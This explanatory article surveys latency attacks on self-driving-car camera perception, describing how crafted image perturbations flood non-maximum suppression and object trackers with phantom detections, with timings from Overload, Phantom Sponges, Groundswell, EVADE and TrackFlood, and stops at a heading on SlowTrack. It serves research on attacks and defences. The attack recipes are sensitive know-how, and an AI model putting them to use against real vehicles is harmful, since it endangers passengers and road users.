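# Latency attacks on camera perception in self-driving cars, and whether they can cause crashes

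## What a latency attack is and where a camera pipeline spends its time

A latency attack is an input crafted to make a computer system use more time or computation than it would for an ordinary input of the same size. In a self-driving car, the input can be the camera image. The attacker alters the image mainly to make the software that detects pedestrians and other vehicles finish late, and any detection errors are secondary. Researchers have built such attacks on camera perception since about 2022, and some report that the delay makes a car crash in simulation. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tabulate representative attacks on perception in their survey of the field, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, and note that none was a full on-road deployment.

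### One frame, start to finish

A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Each frame goes through the perception pipeline, the chain of software that turns camera frames into tracked objects. Preprocessing first resizes the frame to the fixed dimensions that the neural network accepts. The network, an object detector, then turns the pixels into a long list of candidate boxes. Each box has coordinates, a score for how likely it is to contain an object, and scores for each type of object it might be.

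Most candidate boxes don't match a real object, so a confidence filter discards those that score below a threshold. The default is 0.25 in the YOLO detectors that Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues attacked in *Phantom Sponges* (2022). The remaining boxes include many duplicates, because one car tends to produce several overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, discarding every box that overlaps it beyond a set limit, and repeating this with the remaining boxes.

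That yields a list of objects in a single picture. A car also needs to know whether a cyclist in this frame is the same one as in the last, and how fast she is moving. The tracker works this out by predicting where each object it already follows should now be and matching the new boxes to those predictions. It starts a new track for any box without a match. It keeps an unmatched track for a while, since the object may only have passed behind a van. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *SlowTrack* that two complete driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, follow this pattern.

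The tracker sends the list to prediction, which estimates where everything will move next. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes. All of this software is called the driving stack. If the list leaves the tracker late, every later stage gets its input late.

### Which stages a picture can slow down

Preprocessing and the neural network take practically the same time on an empty motorway as at a crowded junction, because the resized picture always has the same number of pixels and the network performs the same multiplications on them whatever they show. The number of candidate boxes is also constant. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a YOLOv5 set-up that produces 25,200 per picture. Running time depends on the scene only after the confidence filter, because the number of boxes that survive it can vary.

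| Stage | What sets its running time | Do more objects cost more time? |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Size of the picture | No |
| Neural network | Size of the picture, design of the network | No |
| Confidence filter | Number of candidates, which is constant | Hardly |
| NMS | Boxes that pass the filter, roughly squared | Yes |
| Tracker: matching | Boxes multiplied by tracks, or worse | Yes |
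| Tracker: updating | Number of tracks | Yes |
| Global motion compensation (some trackers) | The picture itself | No |

The work NMS does grows with the square of the number of boxes because it compares them in pairs. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. With only a few boxes, this growth is hard to see because the fixed overhead of starting the job takes much longer than the comparisons. This is partly why the weakness went unexamined for so long. Developers measured detectors on clean benchmark pictures and high-end graphics processors (GPUs), where NMS takes a negligible share of the time, according to Chen and colleagues.

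The tracker's matching step builds a table with a row for each track and a column for each box, then searches for the best overall pairing. In the worst case, the search time grows with the cube of the number of tracks or boxes, whichever is larger. Unmatched tracks also persist from frame to frame, so many boxes in one frame can add rows to the table in later frames.

A latency attack needs an operation whose processing time depends on the input, such as NMS or the tracker. An attacker can slow both by making the detector report phantom objects, which are detections of things that are not there. The image stays the same size, but an internal list gets longer, which is why a survey by Gu and colleagues compares the attack to a hash-collision attack on a web server, where a few requests each take a very long time to process. The survey distinguishes this from the more familiar denial-of-service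 attack, which relies on a high volume of traffic.

Some recent detectors do without NMS because they learn to produce one box per object. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) timed three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer made by Nvidia, and found that the detector's time under attack stayed within 1% of normal at every strength tested. The tracker that runs after the detector still slowed down. In one test with a detector called RT-DETR, the tracker's median time rose from 3.06 to 6.80 milliseconds, a factor of 2.2, but detector and tracker together took only 1.22 times as long, because the detector's nearly constant time was a large share of the total. Global motion compensation, which corrects for the camera's own movement, also lowers the overall factor because it takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of how many boxes arrive. A slowdown factor therefore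 means little unless we know which stage it describes and how many milliseconds it adds.

### Terms for the attack

A latency attack aims to delay a system's results. In computer security, delivering results in time is called availability. Most research on fooling neural networks instead concerns integrity, the correctness of the results, for instance stickers that make a detector misread a road sign. A pure latency attack leaves the results unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy would miss it.

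In camera pipelines, delayed output is harder to separate from wrong output than the definitions suggest, because the extra work comes from phantom objects, which are themselves wrong answers. The detector can also miss real objects. In the setting that Shapira and colleagues present as their main result, it found 77% of the objects it had found in the clean images. If a car crashes under such an attack, the delay and the corrupted object list are both possible causes, so an experiment has to separate their effects before anyone can blame the latency.

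In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The attacker can then calculate how to change each pixel to raise the scores of junk candidates, and make those changes repeatedly in small steps. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the structure nor the weights, and must either learn by sending queries or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. Most of the experiments on camera pipelines are white-box. Chen and colleagues concede that the white-box setting seems impractical in the real world, but defend it as a way to motivate more robust designs.

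Computing a perturbation for a single frame takes many rounds of calculation (40 to 60 in *TrackFlood*), so an attacker is unlikely to keep up with a live camera. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is one fixed pattern, computed in advance, that works on many frames. The attacker can lay it over the camera feed without recalculating it, but it is generally weaker than a pattern made for one frame.

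The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change the picture, and researchers measure the change with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ordinary digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as brightness levels from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 means that no level may change by more than eight, so a level of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it measures the total change, wherever it falls in the picture.

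An L2 value can't be converted into an L∞ value, or the reverse. In a 640 by 640 pixel colour image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L∞ of 1, the maximum, and an L2 of 1. Shifting every value by eight levels on the original 0 to 255 scale gives an L∞ of only 0.031 but an L2 of about 35. Gu and colleagues warn that the average L2 of 0.021 for *SlowTrack* and the L∞ of 0.031 for *TrackFlood* are not directly comparable, although the numbers are close.

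### Terms for the delay

A deadline is the time by which a result is needed. Slack is the deadline minus the time the result arrives, so it is negative when a frame misses its deadline. The amount by which the frame is late is its tardiness. If a pipeline must finish within 33 milliseconds and normally takes 21, an attack that makes it take 50% longer brings it to 31.5 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline, but an attack that doubles the time brings it to 42 milliseconds and makes the frame 9 milliseconds tardy.

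In *TrackFlood*'s measurements, a universal perturbation at 8/255 made a pipeline of the YOLOv10 detector and the ByteTrack tracker take 1.47 times as long to run, but every frame still met the 33-millisecond deadline.

Averages can hide the slow frames that matter, so engineers look at tail latency, the time taken by the slowest few frames. They usually report it as a percentile such as P99, the time within which 99% of frames finish. Gu and colleagues combined YOLOv10 with a tracker that uses global motion compensation and applied a faint perturbation of 4/255. The median frame took only 1% longer than normal, but the P99 was 40 milliseconds and 7% of frames missed the deadline. This was mostly because one stage of the tracker is slow with or without the attack. A count of missed deadlines under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the count for clean images.

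The effect of a slower tracker also depends on how the software schedules its work. In a pipelined system, the tracker handles one frame while the detector works on the next. Slowing the tracker lowers the frame rate only once the tracker is the slowest stage, and from then on its speed sets the frame rate. The timings in *TrackFlood* come from running the detector and tracker one after the other, and Gu and colleagues say that these timings are neither an upper nor a lower bound for a pipelined system.

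### Sponge examples, and why they did little to images

Attacks on running time began with text. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for inputs that would make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible without being longer than normal inputs. Language models were easy targets. They split text into word fragments called tokens, and unfamiliar spellings take more tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, or seven with one letter mistyped, while a string of letters and slashes of the same length becomes sixteen. An attacker can also make the output longer. Energy use and latency often rose by a factor of about 30. On Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs raised the response time from an average of 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

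Images cannot be attacked in this way, because preprocessing resizes them all to the same dimensions. The attack on image networks instead targets sparsity, the proportion of zeros among a network's intermediate values. Many networks set negative intermediate values to zero, and some specialised chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes how an attacker can search for an image that produces fewer zeros, so that the chip skips fewer multiplications. Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use by only 1 to 3% on a simulated chip of this type, and the differences were too small to observe reliably on GPUs, which in general do not skip scattered zeros. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, a later study also found an increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original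 results.

Shapira and colleagues tried the same attack on a YOLO detector, but it failed. For most images, the great majority of the network's intermediate values were already nonzero, so the attack could remove little of the saving from skipping zeros. They targeted NMS instead, and Ma and colleagues later targeted the tracker.

Speeding up the network does not prevent attacks on the processing that follows it. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) tested detectors after conversion to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for fast execution, and to ONNX, another format. Execution time under the *Overload* attack still rose by factors of 1.1 to 13.5, because the conversion optimised the network but the work after it depended on the picture as much as before. At the low end of that range, the attack barely increased execution time.

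### The claim in five premises

*Sponge Examples* conjectured that an attacker might crash a car by slowing its vision, but did not test this on any vehicle. *SlowTrack* measured crash rates in simulation with Baidu Apollo. Its abstract reports an average crash rate of around 95%, against about 30% for earlier attacks, though its introduction gives 70% for *SlowTrack*. Ma and colleagues, who wrote *SlowTrack*, distinguish a component-level effect, such as a slower tracker, from a system-level effect, such as a collision, and stress that small errors in a component need not change what the vehicle does. Inferring a system-level effect from a component-level one requires five premises.

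1. An altered image adds work to the pipeline, and the alteration can reach the camera. Adding a pattern to an image file is far easier than getting it through a lens.
2. The added work becomes real delay on the hardware that a car uses. More boxes cost a fast GPU much less time than they cost a small embedded computer.
3. The delay exceeds the system's slack. Otherwise every frame still arrives before anyone needs it.
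4. The late picture leads to unsafe control. This depends on the vehicle's speed, its distance from the obstacle, and whether anything in the scene has changed since the last picture that arrived on time.
5. No safeguard intervenes. The software may limit the number of boxes it accepts, or the car may notice that perception has stalled. Shumailov and colleagues mention draft safety standards under which a confused car slows to a stop in its lane and alerts the driver.

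If any one of these conditions fails, the attack may still be a nuisance, but it does not crash the car. They must also all hold in the same attack on the same vehicle, which is harder to show than each one in a separate experiment. For example, in *TrackFlood*, a perturbation of 8/255 is invisible to the eye and caused no missed deadlines with the trackers that spend most of their time on matching. At 32/255, the worst combination ran 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline, but that perturbation is four times as large, and Gu and colleagues present it as a stress test.

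## Overloading the removal of duplicate detections

NMS was the first stage of the camera pipeline that researchers deliberately slowed down, and they have attacked it more than any other. Their attacks can add thousands of boxes to its list, so the claim that an altered image adds work is well supported, at least when the attacker can edit the image file. How much delay the boxes cause is less settled. It varies with the detector, the processor and a few software settings that the early papers did not report. In 2025, a group that re-tested four of the attacks concluded that they were not a practical threat.

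### Counting the comparisons

Suppose the network proposes six boxes for a street scene. Three surround the same car and score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Two surround a pedestrian and score 0.70 and 0.50, and the last covers a wet patch of road and scores 0.10. In detectors such as YOLOv5, each score is the box's objectness (the estimated probability that it contains any object) multiplied by the probability of the most likely object type.

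The confidence filter removes the patch of road because its score of 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.25. NMS sorts the other five boxes by score, takes the top one (the car at 0.90) and measures its overlap with each of the other four. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 10 pixels square and one sits 2 pixels to the side of the other, they share 80 pixels out of 120, for an IoU of 0.67. YOLO's default limit is 0.45, so NMS would delete the lower-scoring box as a duplicate. If the boxes were 5 pixels apart, the IoU would be 0.33 and both would stay.

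In the street scene, NMS compares the top-scoring box, which is on the car, with the other four boxes and removes the other two car boxes. It then compares the higher-scoring pedestrian box with its duplicate and removes the duplicate. After these five comparisons, two boxes remain, one for each object.

If none of the five boxes overlapped, NMS would remove none of them and would make 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 comparisons instead of 5. Ten such boxes need 45 comparisons and twenty need 190. A list of *n* boxes needs up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. The algorithm printed in *Beyond PhantomSponges* (Schoof, Koffas and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs in two nested loops, so the growth is quadratic, not factorial as the paper states. Factorial growth would make even twenty boxes unmanageable for a car's computer.

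This count assumes a program that handles one box at a time. On a GPU, common software calculates the overlap of every pair first and deletes boxes afterwards, so an early deletion saves much less. Chen and colleagues measured this for *Overload* by giving artificial boxes to a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for embedded use. In their best case all the boxes were identical, so the first one eliminated the rest. In their worst case they set the IoU limit so high that no box could eliminate another. The time grew with the square of the number of boxes in both cases, and the worst case took only about twice as long as the best, however long the list was. They summarise the result in a formula:

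*T* = *s*(*C*² + *B* × *C*)

Here *C* is the number of boxes that enter NMS, *B* is the number that leave it, and *s* is a constant that depends on the hardware. The time is 2*sC*² if NMS keeps every box and close to *sC*² if it keeps only one, so an attacker who stops NMS from deleting boxes can at most double the time. In the same tests, increasing the number of boxes that enter NMS raised the time by a factor of up to 20.

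The formula holds only for lists long enough for the comparisons to outweigh the fixed overhead, and that length depends on the GPU.

### Making the detector propose more boxes

Attackers want to maximise running time, but they cannot directly calculate how changing a pixel would affect it, because it also depends on how the computer schedules its jobs and what is in its memory cache. They therefore raise the candidate boxes' scores, which the network computes from the pixels, and rely on the extra boxes to take up time.

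Daedalus, the oldest of these attacks, was designed to make detectors give wrong answers, and any delay was a by-product. As Gu and colleagues describe it in their survey, the attack shrinks false boxes until they no longer overlap enough for NMS to remove them, and its designers demonstrated it with printed posters. *Overload* describes the aim of Daedalus as lowering mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) also describes it as a way to fabricate objects.

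Shapira and colleagues made delay the purpose in *Phantom Sponges*. Their attack searches for a pattern that makes a weighted sum of three terms as small as possible:

total = λ₁ × (shortfall in score) + λ₂ × (size of boxes) + λ₃ × (damage to real detections)

The first term measures how far candidates below the confidence threshold fall short of it. A candidate that scores 0.05 against a threshold of 0.25 contributes 0.20. Once it reaches the threshold it contributes nothing, so the search concentrates on boxes that don't yet qualify. The second term is the average area of the boxes that do qualify. Small boxes overlap less, so NMS deletes fewer of them. The third term grows as the final detections for the altered image diverge from those for the clean image. It is meant to conceal the attack, since an operator would soon notice if every car on the screen vanished.

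The λs are weights that the attacker chooses, and the attack can be very sensitive to them. Schoof and colleagues ran the original attack on the small version of YOLOv5 and found that raising λ₂ from 10 to 20 cut the number of candidates from 7,291 to 107 in one set-up. Clean images had 103, so the attack no longer worked.

*Phantom Sponges* produces a universal perturbation. The attacker starts with a black image, which changes nothing when added to a frame. They then repeatedly adjust each pixel in the direction that lowers the total over a batch of training frames, and shrink the pattern whenever it exceeds the perturbation budget. The attacker needs a copy of the detector and a sample of its training images, but only has to run this search once.

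Chen and colleagues thought this approach was needlessly complicated. Keeping boxes apart could gain a factor of two at most, and earlier attacks used a lot of memory and computing time to track the overlaps between pairs of boxes. *Overload* therefore maximises confidence alone. To make room for more phantoms, it adds spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a weight. A cell's weight falls when the cell is already dense with boxes, or when further changes there produce no new ones, and this shifts the attack towards emptier parts of the image. The calculation is specific to each image.

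On the Jetson NX, the small version of YOLOv5 took about 16.4 milliseconds to process a typical clean image and 13 times as long under attack, or about 213 milliseconds. The even smaller nano version went from 11.5 milliseconds to about 127. The attack produced more than 20,000 of the 25,200 possible candidates for over 90% of the images with the small version and over 60% with nano. While the small version spends 213 milliseconds on one image, a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers six more, which the software has to queue or drop.

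Chen and colleagues presented this as a potential threat to every detector that uses NMS and called the attack "NMS-agnostic". Gu and colleagues point out that the term means only that the attack isn't tied to one version of NMS, since it still works by multiplying the number of candidates.

Later measurements give mixed support to *Overload*'s simpler method. In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi compared the attacks on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. With the small YOLOv5, *Overload* produced 15,400 candidates and took 31.0 milliseconds in total. *Phantom Sponges*, with the protection for real detections switched off, produced 18,900 and took 39.8 milliseconds. On the newer YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, the two attacks were about equally slow.

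### What the extra boxes cost in milliseconds

Schoof and colleagues tried to strengthen *Phantom Sponges* by replacing its area term with one that directly lowers the average overlap between all pairs of boxes. For some images the new term needed more memory than the computer had, so the attack used the old one instead. The researchers report that NMS time on the small YOLOv5 could rise by 550%, though percentages can make these attacks sound worse than they are.

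That figure appears to come from a setting in which NMS went from 0.8 to 5.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The whole detector slowed by about 50%, from 9.5 to 14.2 milliseconds, and still found 54% of the original objects. The same paper's list of contributions describes the new attack as up to 550% more effective than the original. But at those weights the original attack had failed, with 107 candidates. With better weights, the original attack had raised NMS to 7.5 milliseconds and the whole detector to 16.4, although only 40% of the real detections survived.

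The new term seems to help a little. With a smaller perturbation and the same weights for both attacks, NMS took 3.6 milliseconds instead of 2.9, and the detector kept 62% of the real objects instead of 53%. The 0.7-millisecond difference may be too small for the equipment to measure reliably. Schoof and colleagues timed the nano version on clean images in both sets of tests, and the averages differed by 1.2 milliseconds (9.8 and 11.0).

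Xia and colleagues took a different approach to preserving the real detections. The top of a car camera's picture is mostly sky and the bottom is mostly road. They sampled 2,000 images from a large driving dataset and found that a horizontal band covering the middle 30% of the picture contained over 71% of the objects. Their attack, Groundswell, leaves a band like this untouched and places a universal pattern above and below it. During training, the band widens or narrows until it contains the share of objects the attacker wants to preserve.

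They tested the small versions of three YOLO generations on the RTX 3090. The table gives the results for clean images and for Groundswell at its most aggressive and most cautious settings.

| Detector | Image | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Real objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Clean | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | Aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18% |
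| YOLOv5 | Cautious | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64% |
| YOLOv8 | Clean | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100% |
| YOLOv8 | Aggressive | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21% |
| YOLOv8 | Cautious | 4,400 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 70% |
| YOLOv11 | Clean | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100% |
| YOLOv11 | Aggressive | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 9% |
| YOLOv11 | Cautious | 6,200 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 50% |

Going from 101 to 19,000 boxes raises the number of possible pairs from 5,050 to about 180 million, a factor of nearly 36,000. NMS took only 18 times as long. The clean time consists mostly of fixed overhead, and a graphics card handles a great many pairs at once. (In their text, Xia and colleagues describe the rise in candidates as more than 300-fold and the rise in time as about 250%. Gu and colleagues note that the tabulated values work out at 188-fold and a total time 2.7 times as long.)

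Xia and colleagues set a limit of 30 milliseconds, which they describe as a requirement for Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels on the standard scale of driving automation. But according to the survey, the scale defines no such deadline, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and how the car's software works. Even if we accept the limit, the attacks that Xia's team compared on the RTX 3090 exceeded it only on YOLOv5, and each attack that exceeded it also made more than 60% of the real objects disappear. Losing those objects is a bigger problem for a car than the added delay, which was at most 26 milliseconds in those tests.

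When the attacker tries to stay hidden, Groundswell performs about as well as the older *Phantom Sponges*. *Phantom Sponges* reached 24.9 milliseconds with 63% of the objects preserved, and Groundswell reached 24.0 milliseconds with 64%. Groundswell's main advantage is that it needs 80% less training time and half the computing resources. Xia and colleagues propose to deliver the pattern with a sticker on the lens or a projector, but they tested it only on image files.

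### The EVADE re-test

All these results came from people building attacks, most of whom chose the detector, hardware and settings themselves. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) checked how well such results carry over to realistic deployments. They applied their framework, EVADE, to the four attacks with public code: Daedalus, *Phantom Sponges*, *Overload* and *Beyond PhantomSponges*. Their abstract concludes that the attacks don't produce the claimed slowdowns and are, in their current form, "just fantasy".

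The test was much broader than any of the original ones. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, it covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three model file formats, three datasets and three defences. The team generated 114 sets of attacked images. They also tested models after INT8 quantisation, which stores a network's numbers as 8-bit integers so that it runs faster on small devices.

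They first tested whether an attack built for one model works on another. None of the four attacks worked on a different version of YOLO, or even on a different size of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the car runs. The universal patterns from *Phantom Sponges* and *Beyond PhantomSponges* also failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets showed driving scenes. This is a serious weakness because an attack on a live camera needs a pattern that works on scenes it was not trained on.

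Changing the model's file format did not stop the attacks, so an attacker can build the image on a research copy of the model and expect it to work on the version converted for the car's computer. *Overload* also worked on the INT8 models.

To examine the delay, the team then timed NMS on increasingly long artificial lists of boxes on each platform. They used the resulting curves to find how many boxes an attack would need to exceed the delay that various applications can tolerate, which is between 100 and 500 milliseconds. When NMS ran on a GPU, an attack would need more boxes than any of the detectors could produce.

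A detector's design limits how many candidate boxes it can propose. EVADE puts the maximum at about 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so a full YOLOv8 list needs only about a tenth as many comparisons as a full YOLOv5 list. The attacks that Xia and colleagues ran on YOLOv8 stayed within its limit, producing between 4,400 and 7,200 candidates however aggressive they were.

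When NMS ran on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead, attacks on YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds, while those on YOLOv8 stayed below 500 milliseconds. Attacks on NMS can therefore cause delays long enough to matter, but only with an older detector and a pipeline that runs NMS on the CPU.

Finally, the team tested three defences of different kinds against all four attacks. Each defence removed the attacks' effect on the number of detections left after NMS.

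### A limit on the wrong side of NMS

The last result is weaker than it looks, because the number of boxes NMS outputs is a poor guide to how long it took. Gu and colleagues explain why from the code of Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. The software filters the candidates by confidence, sorts them and keeps at most 30,000, a limit set by the option max_nms. It then runs NMS on all the remaining candidates, and only then cuts the results to the limit set by max_det, 300 by default.

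The first option could limit the work, but it is set to 30,000 boxes and never takes effect, because neither detector can propose that many. The second, max_det, shortens the list only after NMS has compared the boxes, so if 19,000 boxes enter NMS, the computer still has to process them all. In the survey's terms, max_det is an emission cap because it limits what leaves a stage. Only an admission cap, which limits what enters a stage, would reduce the work.

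EVADE's main recommendation was to lower max_det. Reducing it from the default of 300 to 10 cut the number of boxes left after NMS under the four attacks from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Because max_det caps the number of boxes NMS returns, this drop doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. Clean images also lost a detection, with six at the default setting and five at the lower one.

EVADE's criticism of the earlier experiments still holds despite this objection. The original experiments ran all four attacks with max_det at 30,000, which effectively removes the limit. Monteuuis and colleagues consider that setting unrealistic for most applications, and it leaves every stage after NMS with thousands of phantoms to process. The default setting passes at most 300 boxes per frame to the tracker, which partly protects it, although false tracks from earlier frames can still accumulate.

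### Disagreement over the delay

The conclusion about GPUs is partly inferred, because the team estimated the delays from the curves for artificial boxes instead of timing each attack on each of the seven platforms. This is reasonable if the delay depends almost entirely on the number of boxes, as the measurements by Chen and colleagues suggest. It is less reliable if attacked images cause other delays that a test of NMS alone would miss.

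There is some reason to think they do. *Can't Slow me Down* traced part of the slowdown to the transfer of data between GPU and CPU, which earlier papers had not discussed. Whether a test includes this transfer time depends on where the timer starts and stops. The paper also reports that its defence raised the speed of an attacked detector from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, another embedded computer. At 13 frames a second, each frame takes about 77 milliseconds, which is within EVADE's strictest limit of 100 milliseconds but more than twice the interval between frames at 30 frames a second.

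The original *Overload* result is harder to reconcile with EVADE. Chen and colleagues measured about 213 milliseconds on the Jetson NX, which is beyond the lower end of EVADE's range. The high max_det setting may explain some of the gap, since more surviving boxes mean more data to copy and process. The NMS software or the device may explain the rest. Gu and colleagues complain that the original papers didn't state several decisive settings, including the image resolution, confidence threshold and NMS implementation, so it's hard to tell which of these matters most.

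The choice of time limit matters at least as much. A detector that takes 41.4 milliseconds fails the 30-millisecond standard that Xia and colleagues use, but is 59 milliseconds within EVADE's limit for even the most demanding application. The two groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the attack worked. Neither limit is based on measurements of how late a particular car can receive its detections before it drives unsafely, so neither can establish whether the attack would work on an actual vehicle.

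EVADE also covers only one family of detectors, and the transfer results in particular might not hold for others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker who is unsure of the model could exploit the weaknesses of several in a single image. Another attack, *Steal Now and Attack Later*, assembles its images from components the attacker collected beforehand. According to the survey, it created phantom objects in several common detectors and in Google's commercial image-recognition service without any knowledge of the models. This suggests that an attacker may not need an exact copy of the target to create phantoms. But the experiments did not include timing on the kind of hardware used in cars, so they don't show that the phantoms caused much delay.

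EVADE also left out DetStorm because its code was not public. DetStorm is a projector attack that Muller, Song and colleagues present in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that it shares the weaknesses of *Phantom Sponges*, but they didn't test this. Monteuuis and Petit also helped to write the DetStorm paper, which puts them in an unusual position to judge.

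### Where the attacks still cost time

Xia and colleagues' own attack results support much of EVADE's case. They had full knowledge of the models and a generous perturbation budget, but none of their attacks on YOLOv8 or YOLOv11 added more than about 6 milliseconds to the total time. They used a powerful graphics card, and the delay would be longer on a small computer. Still, the added delay shrinks from one generation of YOLO to the next mainly because the list of candidates gets shorter, which happens on any hardware.

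EVADE's own results don't support the word "fantasy" for every system. YOLOv5 on a CPU can be very slow under attack, and the embedded measurements suggest that an attack may also slow a small GPU enough to make it miss frames. The attacker would need the right model, but Xia and colleagues point out that anyone can download the weights when a vehicle runs a publicly documented system, such as Autoware with YOLOv5. A manufacturer that trains its own detector and keeps the weights private is much better protected if the transfer results hold.

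In *TrackFlood*, a later paper on latency attacks, Gu and colleagues cite EVADE's criticism as one reason they timed everything on the target computer and kept their results for faint perturbations separate from the stress test. They also chose detectors without NMS, and attacks that overload NMS don't directly carry over to these.

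## Overloading the object tracker

Unlike NMS, which starts afresh with every frame, a tracker keeps a record of objects from earlier frames, including those that have dropped out of sight. An attacker who can get only a few hundred phantoms into each frame can therefore still build up thousands of tracks. Ma and colleagues designed *SlowTrack* to exploit this. In their tests on desktop graphics cards, it slowed a pipeline from about 21 milliseconds per frame to more than a second. In a later test of a related attack on an embedded computer, the delay was much smaller, about 137 milliseconds, but the attack also filled the tracker's output with false objects.

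### Following an object from frame to frame

Researchers call the usual combination of a detector and a tracker "tracking by detection". *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced SORT, a tracker that uses this method in its simplest form. For every track, SORT stores a box's position, area and proportions, and how fast the position and area are changing.

When a new frame arrives, the tracker predicts where each box should now be, assuming the object has kept its speed. If the centre of a cyclist's box was 400 pixels from the left edge in the last frame and has been moving right at 6 pixels per frame, the tracker predicts that it will now be at 406 pixels.

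The tracker then measures the overlap between every predicted box and every new detection. Suppose the cyclist's box is 40 pixels wide and the detector now puts its centre at 408, at the predicted height. The two boxes share 38 pixels of a combined width of 42, so their IoU is 0.90. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two sets, finds the pairs with the best total overlap, and the tracker rejects any pair that overlaps too little. For each accepted pair, a Kalman filter combines the prediction and the detection, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. The cyclist's new position falls between 406 and 408, and the filter adjusts its estimate of her speed to match.

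A detection that matches no existing track could be a new object or a mistake, so the tracker confirms a new track only after the detector has found the object in *H* consecutive frames. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for *R* frames before deleting it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of *H* = 6 (0.2 seconds) and *R* = 60 (2 seconds) for a camera running at 30 frames a second.

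Both thresholds protect the car from the detector's mistakes. A false detection that disappears within *H* frames never becomes a confirmed track, and a pedestrian who is briefly out of sight doesn't lose her track. The thresholds also make the tracker hard to fool. To erase a stop sign, an attacker has to hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues estimate that this takes a success rate of at least 98%, which no attack they knew of could reach.

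This robustness takes extra computation, because the tracker keeps working on objects it can't see. ByteTrack, a tracker used in several of the latency experiments, keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. It leaves these tracks out of its output but still predicts their positions and tries to match them in every frame (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *ByteTrack*). ByteTrack also makes a second pass, comparing leftover tracks with low-scoring boxes that most trackers throw away. A low score often means that something is partly hiding a real object. The second pass recovers many such objects, but it also adds a second set of comparisons that an attacker can enlarge.

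### How lost tracks pile up

An early tracker by Bewley and colleagues deleted lost tracks partly to keep their number from growing without limit. With *R* set to 1, it processed 260 frames a second on a single processor core, or just under 4 milliseconds per frame. However, it treated an object that reappeared after more than a moment as new, with no history, and later trackers used a longer *R* to avoid this.

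A small example shows what an attacker can do with a longer *R*. Suppose the detector passes on at most five boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for four frames, as in an illustration by Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, a paper on defending trackers. To keep things simple, let one sighting be enough to create a track. In a normal scene with two pedestrians, the tracker compares two tracks with two boxes, which makes four pairs. The attacker instead shows five phantoms per frame and moves them around the picture:

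| Frame | Where the five phantoms appear | Tracks at the start | Pairs to compare | Tracks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Region B | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | Region C | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| 4 | Region D | 15 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | Region A again | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 6 | Region B again | 20 | 100 | 20 |

In frame 5, the tracks in region A have gone unmatched for three frames and are close to deletion. A single match prevents this, because trackers reset the count of missed frames to zero after each match, as the SORT pseudocode in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) shows. From then on, the attacker only has to keep cycling through the regions. The tracker compares 100 pairs per frame, 25 times the normal number, although the detector never passes on more than five boxes.

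With at most *D* boxes per frame, the pool can therefore grow to about *R* × *D* tracks, which gives about *R* × *D*² pairs. The exact limit on tracks is slightly higher, (*R* + 1) × *D*, because a track last seen *R* frames ago is still in the pool. For ByteTrack with 500 boxes and 30 frames, the simpler formula gives 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million pairs per frame. Lowering the cap on boxes helps, since halving *D* divides the number of pairs by four, but the pool can still grow to about *R* times the cap.

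### SlowTrack's timetable

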